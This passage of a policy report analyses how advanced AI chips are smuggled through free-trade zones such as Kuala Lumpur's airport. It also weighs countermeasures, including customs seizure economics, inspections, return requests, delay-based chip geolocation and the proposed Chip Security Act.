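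The formula leaves out freight, storage and front companies. If these cost the smuggler 20% of the purchase price whether or not customs seizes the goods, the break-even rate at a 50% markup falls from 33% to 20%. The formula also leaves out fines and prison. If the smuggler pays a fine F whenever customs seizes the goods, the break-even rate becomes mV/(V(1 + m) + F). The next table applies this to the $12 million consignment, using the largest fine for a company under Malaysia's section 12 and the maximum American civil penalty.

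| Markup | No fine | RM20 million fine (about $4.9 million) | $24 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 26% | 14% |

These fines deter only people who expect to pay them, and the owner of a foreign shell company may expect to lose only the servers. A prison sentence is harder to value in dollars, but it could deter someone willing to risk money, especially a local forwarder who earns a small fee and can't easily leave the country.

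Prices and attitudes to risk would also change the result. More seizures would make chips scarcer in China and raise the markup, which would attract some smugglers back. But a small smuggler with one consignment might give up at a seizure rate well below break-even, because losing it would be ruinous.

The two calculations together show how much depends on truthful values. In the targeting example, if values are truthful, inspecting every flagged consignment would catch 80% of the diverted ones, far above any break-even rate in the table. If values are false, it would catch 20%, and diversion at a 30% markup would still be profitable without a fine.

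Because p covers the whole journey, no airport has to reach these rates alone. Three customs services that each had an independent 10% chance of finding the servers would together stop 27% of consignments.

### Displacement and international standards

A smuggler can also avoid a strict airport. Suppose KLIA raised its seizure rate to 40% while another hub stayed at 5%. On a $12 million consignment sold at a 50% markup, a smuggler would lose an average of $1.2 million through KLIA and make an average of $5.1 million through the other hub. Even if the new route cost an extra $200,000, the smuggler would change airports. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling shifts between airports this way, but servers are easy to redirect because they are worth so much more than it costs to ship them.

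A smuggler who moves to another hub still needs a new forwarder, new front companies and a plausible reason for the route, and each new partner could inform the police. A reform in one country therefore helps somewhat, but neighbouring hubs would achieve more by introducing similar rules at about the same time.

The international standards that might bring this about are mostly voluntary, and the binding ones are narrow:

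- **The Revised Kyoto Convention** gives customs the right to check goods in a free zone at any time. This rule is in an optional annex, so a country can join the convention without accepting it. It also gives officers a right to inspect without requiring them to use it.
- **UN Security Council Resolution 1540** binds all states, but it concerns weapons of mass destruction.
- **The treaty on illicit tobacco** requires its members to control cigarettes in transit. There is no equivalent for AI chips.
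- **The WCO** publishes guidance on free zones and a wider framework for supply-chain security. By November 2019, 171 states had said they intended to apply the framework, but it is not a treaty.
- **The OECD's recommendation of October 2019** calls for customs and police to have direct oversight of trade in zones. It contains a code of conduct for "clean" zones, which covers the duties of both governments and operators. In 2020 its 37 adherents were all OECD members. Malaysia and Singapore do not belong to the organisation, though non-members can also adhere.

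The World Free Zones Organization, an industry group, offers a voluntary certificate based partly on the OECD code. A zone fills in a questionnaire about itself, and an independent assessor then visits. A certificate could help an honest zone attract customers, but the worst zones are the least likely to apply.

Most countries could legally inspect goods in transit more than they do. *Free Trade Zones in Non-EU countries*, a paper by the European trademark association ECTA, points out that the trade agreement guaranteeing freedom of transit also allows governments to limit that freedom to enforce certain laws. Malaysia relies on the agreement's security exceptions for its chip permit.

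#### Why practice lags behind the standards

Moiseienko and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives. A host country has a strong reason to stop dangerous imports and a weaker one to stop untaxed goods from leaking out of a zone. It may have almost no reason to stop goods that are only passing through, because the harm occurs elsewhere. They call this attitude a "transit culture". Competition reinforces it, since a port that adds paperwork may lose business to one that doesn't.

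The researchers also found confusion over who was responsible for what. Governments expect operators to run their zones, and operators expect tenants to obey the rules, but the researchers found no meaningful and consistent monitoring of operators in any of the four countries they studied. The WCO has noted that governments often fail to consult customs when they design a zone. Singapore's licences directly address the monitoring problem, at least in their written terms.

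Outside pressure can change these incentives. The European Union put Morocco on a list of countries with harmful tax practices in 2018, partly because of its free zones, and Morocco then rewrote its tax rules. Moiseienko and colleagues suggest a similar international review to identify zones that are major centres of illicit trade. The new American licence rules for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also add pressure, but they apply to every buyer in a country, however well its zones are run. A review of individual zones would give operators more to gain from strict checks.

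### Corruption

All these measures rely on people whom a smuggler could bribe. A smuggler who stands to make $6 million on one consignment could offer an officer or warehouse manager $100,000, which is less than 2% of the profit. More inspections can create more opportunities for bribery, because any officer who can hold a crate could be bribed to release it.

Moiseienko and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which found that very few zone operators had taken measures against corruption. In Panama, people at one of the researchers' workshops said a single electronic portal for zone paperwork had reduced opportunities for bribes, because traders no longer had to visit each agency in person.

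Automatic permit checks could have a similar effect, provided that officers can't quietly override them. The system could record who released each flagged consignment and why, and send a random sample of those decisions to an office outside the airport. It could also assign inspections at random, so that a smuggler wouldn't know which officer to bribe. Neither safeguard would stop a corrupt official who controlled the database, which is a good reason for the licensing agency and customs to keep separate records and compare them.

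## What sellers, licensing agencies and the hardware itself can report

Most of the measures in the previous section need the cooperation of the country that hosts the zone. Without that cooperation, a manufacturer can still ask its customer where the servers are, BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and a chip can respond to a signal sent over the internet. But a server in a free zone is usually switched off in a crate, sometimes for weeks, and some of these methods work only on a running machine.

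Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rated how reliably each would catch state-linked buyers, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers who supply banned customers. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. The last column of the table applies their descriptions to a crated server in a free zone.

| Method | Rating | Does it work on a switched-off server in a zone? |
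|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Yes, if the warehouse keeps honest records |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes, if inspectors know the address and can get in |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Only if the warehouse has suitable cameras |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Yes, if the warehouse keeper cooperates |
| Returning a chip at short notice | High | Yes, but the chip has to leave the zone |
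| Timing a chip's replies | High | No |
| Stricter checks on the buyer | Medium | They take place before the sale |

### Tracing chips on paper

An auditor who traces chips through shipping and warehouse records first checks that the sale was authorised. The licence, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement should all agree on the parties, quantities and destination.

None of this requires a running server. In the earlier example of the Mumbai buyer, the stock record would show whether the 30 crates were still at KLIA. A manufacturer could get the right to see that record through its sales contract, without going through Malaysian customs.

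The contract binds only the first buyer, however. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers or a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, which mostly sell to resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips, so they have little legal reason to track a server beyond the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

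### Inspections and return requests

Inspectors on site check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, but BIS often lacks a list of the chips that should be there. Its licence and export records show how much a buyer has received over time, but not what the buyer still has, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Foreign data centres with advance approval to receive chips, known as validated end users, must already keep these logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending this requirement to others. BIS could then also ask for the address of every warehouse, so inspectors would know about servers waiting in a free zone.

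Even without serial numbers, an inspector may notice that a building is too small for the chips a company claims to keep there. This check works better for data centres, which need space, power and cooling, than for warehouses, where workers can stack crates.

The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case shows that inspectors also have to check what is inside the crates. Avellar and Grunewald report that the indictment alleges one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend collecting the names and credentials of all attendees before the inspection. The strongest test of the equipment is to switch on a sample and verify each chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key. If the warehouse can't power an AI server, the inspector could ask the owner to move one or two to a site that can.

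Video inspections cost less. Fixed cameras can monitor a site continuously, or an auditor can direct an employee who walks around with a camera. The main danger is a fake feed, which AI can now generate in real time. An auditor can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular server. At KLIA, an auditor could choose three crates out of 30 and ask the warehouse keeper to open them on camera. This would help when an honest forwarder has a dishonest customer, but would be less useful if the forwarder is part of the scheme.

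Return requests would let BIS check chips without site visits. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate by an established courier. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. The short deadline is meant to show that a chip was already in the country when the request arrived.

Suppose a buyer has 1,000 chips on record and has diverted 100 of them. Requests to 20 randomly chosen chips would have about an 88% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If the buyer had diverted only ten, the chance would be about 18%, so the method is much better at finding large-scale diversion than small-scale diversion.

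Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on data centres to be small because operators already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Returning a chip from a free zone is harder, because somebody would have to unpack the server, remove the chip and take it through customs to the embassy, which is in the principal customs area. Malaysia might need to create a fast procedure for this, so the method depends partly on the host country.

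BIS would also need a registry of serial numbers and owners, updated after each resale. Ansari considers one feasible in the near term, partly because few factories make advanced chips. Recording later sales between foreign companies would be harder and would need help from resellers and their governments.

### Timing a chip's replies

A delay-based check relies on the fact that signals have a maximum speed. It takes four steps:

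1. A landmark server, a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
3. The landmark server verifies the signature and records the round-trip time, t.
4. If signals travel at speed c, the message covered a total distance of at most ct. Half of that was the outward trip, so the chip is within ct/2 of the server.

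Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 km away. It could be in Singapore, about 300 km away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there by fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed, the limit would be 900 km, which still rules out Hong Kong.

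A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip might be far away or it might be nearby on a congested network. At 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. Landmark servers therefore have to be close to where the chips are supposed to be, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor, but precise enough to distinguish either from China.

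Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same underlying study, gives less than $1 million over several years. Even the highest figure is about the value of one 30-server consignment each year.

Someone who controls the network or a landmark server can manipulate the timing. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method highly, but they warn that it provides little visibility during shipping and warehousing. A chip can't sign anything without power and a network connection. If the KLIA servers had supported delay-based checks, they would have sent no response from the warehouse, whether they were going to a lawful buyer or a smuggler.

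Officials could treat a server's long silence as a warning. Suppose a factory ships 30 servers on 1 June and the registry expects their first reply within 90 days. If a smuggler flies them out of KLIA on 22 June and they are running in China by 1 July, the alarm comes on 30 August, two months after they started running. A shorter deadline would produce more false alarms, because many data halls open late. If owners had to declare where silent servers were stored, inspectors could visit and test explanations like Nvidia's, that Megaspeed's missing processors were in warehouses.

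### Authorising chips over 5G

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter form of delay-based checking that would remove the irregular delays of ordinary internet traffic and stop a chip from working if it fails the check.

One design puts a 5G radio in the same sealed package as the AI chip, so that replies bypass the server's software, which the owner controls. Each approved data centre has a private 5G cell run by a licensed telecoms company. A regulator sends a challenge through that cell, and the chip returns a protected reply that includes the cell's identity. The regulator checks the reply's timing and compares the identity with the telecoms company's records. If both pass, the chip receives a short-lived permission to compute, called a lease. When the lease expires, the chip stops until it passes another check.

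An attacker could keep the chip in a banned country and relay its messages by fibre to an approved cell. The relay adds delay, but the attacker can hide some of it if honest replies vary in timing. If T is the longest reply time the regulator accepts and T_min is the fastest honest reply time, the attacker can hide a relay distance of up to about c(T − T_min)/2.

The researchers estimated this distance by simulating 20 cells with 1,000 checks each. On ordinary 5G, honest replies varied by 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 km, farther than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong. On a low-latency form of 5G, the variation fell to 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 260 km. The low-latency system rejected 27% of checks relayed over 150 km and all of those relayed over 300 km.

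It also rejected about one honest check in a thousand, so the design uses leases. An earlier proposal, PowerCATS, permanently erased the chip's key after a failure. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated results, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips, whereas with leases none lost more than one round.

These results depend on favourable assumptions. Each simulated cell had one chip and no other traffic, whereas a real data centre might have thousands of chips. The researchers did not simulate the comparison with the telecoms company's records, and they assumed that nobody could tamper with the chip's package. No current AI chip has such a radio, so the system could not cover chips already in circulation.

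Although the paper's title refers to trafficking, the system checks chips at approved sites, not in transit. A server in a crate at KLIA would have no lease and no power for its radio. The system could still discourage diversion by making the chips less useful to the final buyer. A smuggler who expects a 50% markup breaks even when buyers refuse to pay for one chip in three, the same share as in the earlier calculation for seizures.

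Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could contain accelerometers and shut down or alert the authorities after sustained, unexpected movement. The accelerometers would need a battery while the server was switched off, and the chips would need some way to tell expected movement from unexpected. An accelerometer would record much the same movement on a lawful flight from KLIA to Mumbai as on an unlawful one to China. A battery-powered tracker in the crate that reports its position would be more informative, although the server might not be with it.

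### Licence conditions and export auditors

Since November 2026, BIS has required licences for many sales to Malaysia. It can attach conditions to these licences, which gives it more influence over storage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that licences identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. They would also give exemptions to companies with good records, provided those companies report every resale or relocation.

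Suppose a Malaysian company gets a licence for 30 servers for a data centre in Johor, and has to store them in the KLIA zone until the hall is ready. BIS could require the company to name the warehouse, report before moving the servers and send their serial numbers within a week of delivery. The licence could also set the route, so an unplanned flight would breach it even if the company claimed the destination was lawful. These conditions work while the servers are switched off, and a missed report would alert BIS much sooner than a chip's failure to reply after 90 days.

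But licence conditions bind only people who need a licence. A smuggler could avoid them by declaring a final destination for which BIS requires no licence, with KLIA as a stop on the way. A dishonest recipient could also confirm a delivery that never took place, so BIS would have to verify some of the confirmations.

Sellers can catch some of these cases before shipment. In its guidance, BIS also tells them to look for orders that do not fit the customer's business or equipment that does not suit the declared location. An example would be an order of liquid-cooled servers for a building with no liquid cooling. BIS also forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

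For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers identify the buyer's owners and directors, obtain the data centre's address and check the names against American restriction lists. Software can search company records for hidden links, but it can miss them if the records are incomplete. Sellers could also ask where the servers will be stored if the data centre isn't ready. The answer would give inspectors an address, and a refusal to answer would be another warning sign.

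BIS has too few staff to follow up many of these answers. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, almost double its 2026 funding, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even that to be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to trace documents, inspect sites and review sellers' checks on customers. No such system exists yet. The auditors would file reports in a standard format, and BIS would use software to compare these with licences and export filings to find buyers whom nobody had checked.

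Private auditors would be useful in free zones because a sales contract could give them access to the warehouse without the government-to-government arrangements that BIS officers need. However, an auditor whom the seller chooses and pays has a reason not to find problems. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and repeating some of their inspections.

Warehouse workers, drivers and sales staff can also report suspicious shipments. They can notice that someone has changed a label or a destination while the servers are still in their crates. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Singapore's largest server case began with a tip, so tips may be one of the more practical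 ways to learn about goods in storage.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of chip tracking. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency.

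Supporters have since attached the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill's text came out on 8 December with new chip-tracking requirements, and that a House vote was possible that week. The Act was not yet law at that point.

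*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled products that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. If the final version keeps that deadline and becomes law in December 2026, the department would have to impose the requirement by December 2027.

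The department could choose location checks, but it could also choose a mechanism that does not involve the chip, such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that periodic inspections could give a company time to hide evidence and that the bill should require random ones. For free zones, the limit to the "approved destination" matters more. An audit at a Johor data centre could show that servers were missing, but it would not cover the KLIA warehouse where they were last seen. To cover the warehouse, the department would have to use its wider power to require techniques that detect diversion.

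Nvidia is developing its own location software, which estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald say it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The software is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that whoever operates the server containing the chip can disable or remove it. An honest company might use it to reassure its suppliers, but a smuggler has no reason to. As long as the software is voluntary, its absence does not show that a chip was smuggled.

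The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The working H100 prototype is better evidence than a private conversation, but it shows only that tracking is feasible for chips in use.

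Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors in chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a reply. His objection applies more strongly to the 5G proposal, which lets someone outside the data centre stop the chip from computing. Ansari adds that many governments would not accept one country being able to disable their hardware remotely.

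The effect on privacy depends on what the software sends. A reply showing that a chip is within 600 km of Kuala Lumpur reveals less than the delivery address on an invoice, and Avellar and Grunewald classify the method as non-invasive. Software that also reports a chip's status could reveal how busy a data centre is. A law could limit this by requiring only the signed reply and its timing.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for landmark servers. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million chips, is $12.50 a chip. Some industry groups are more concerned that foreign customers will avoid American chips if they are tracked. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which companies that support the bill reject this argument. The bill's supporters say tracking would make it safer to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia.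 The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* similarly says that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Looser controls and larger shipments could appeal to Malaysian data centres now that many of their purchases need a licence, but this statement is a finding in the draft and would not oblige BIS to relax its rules.
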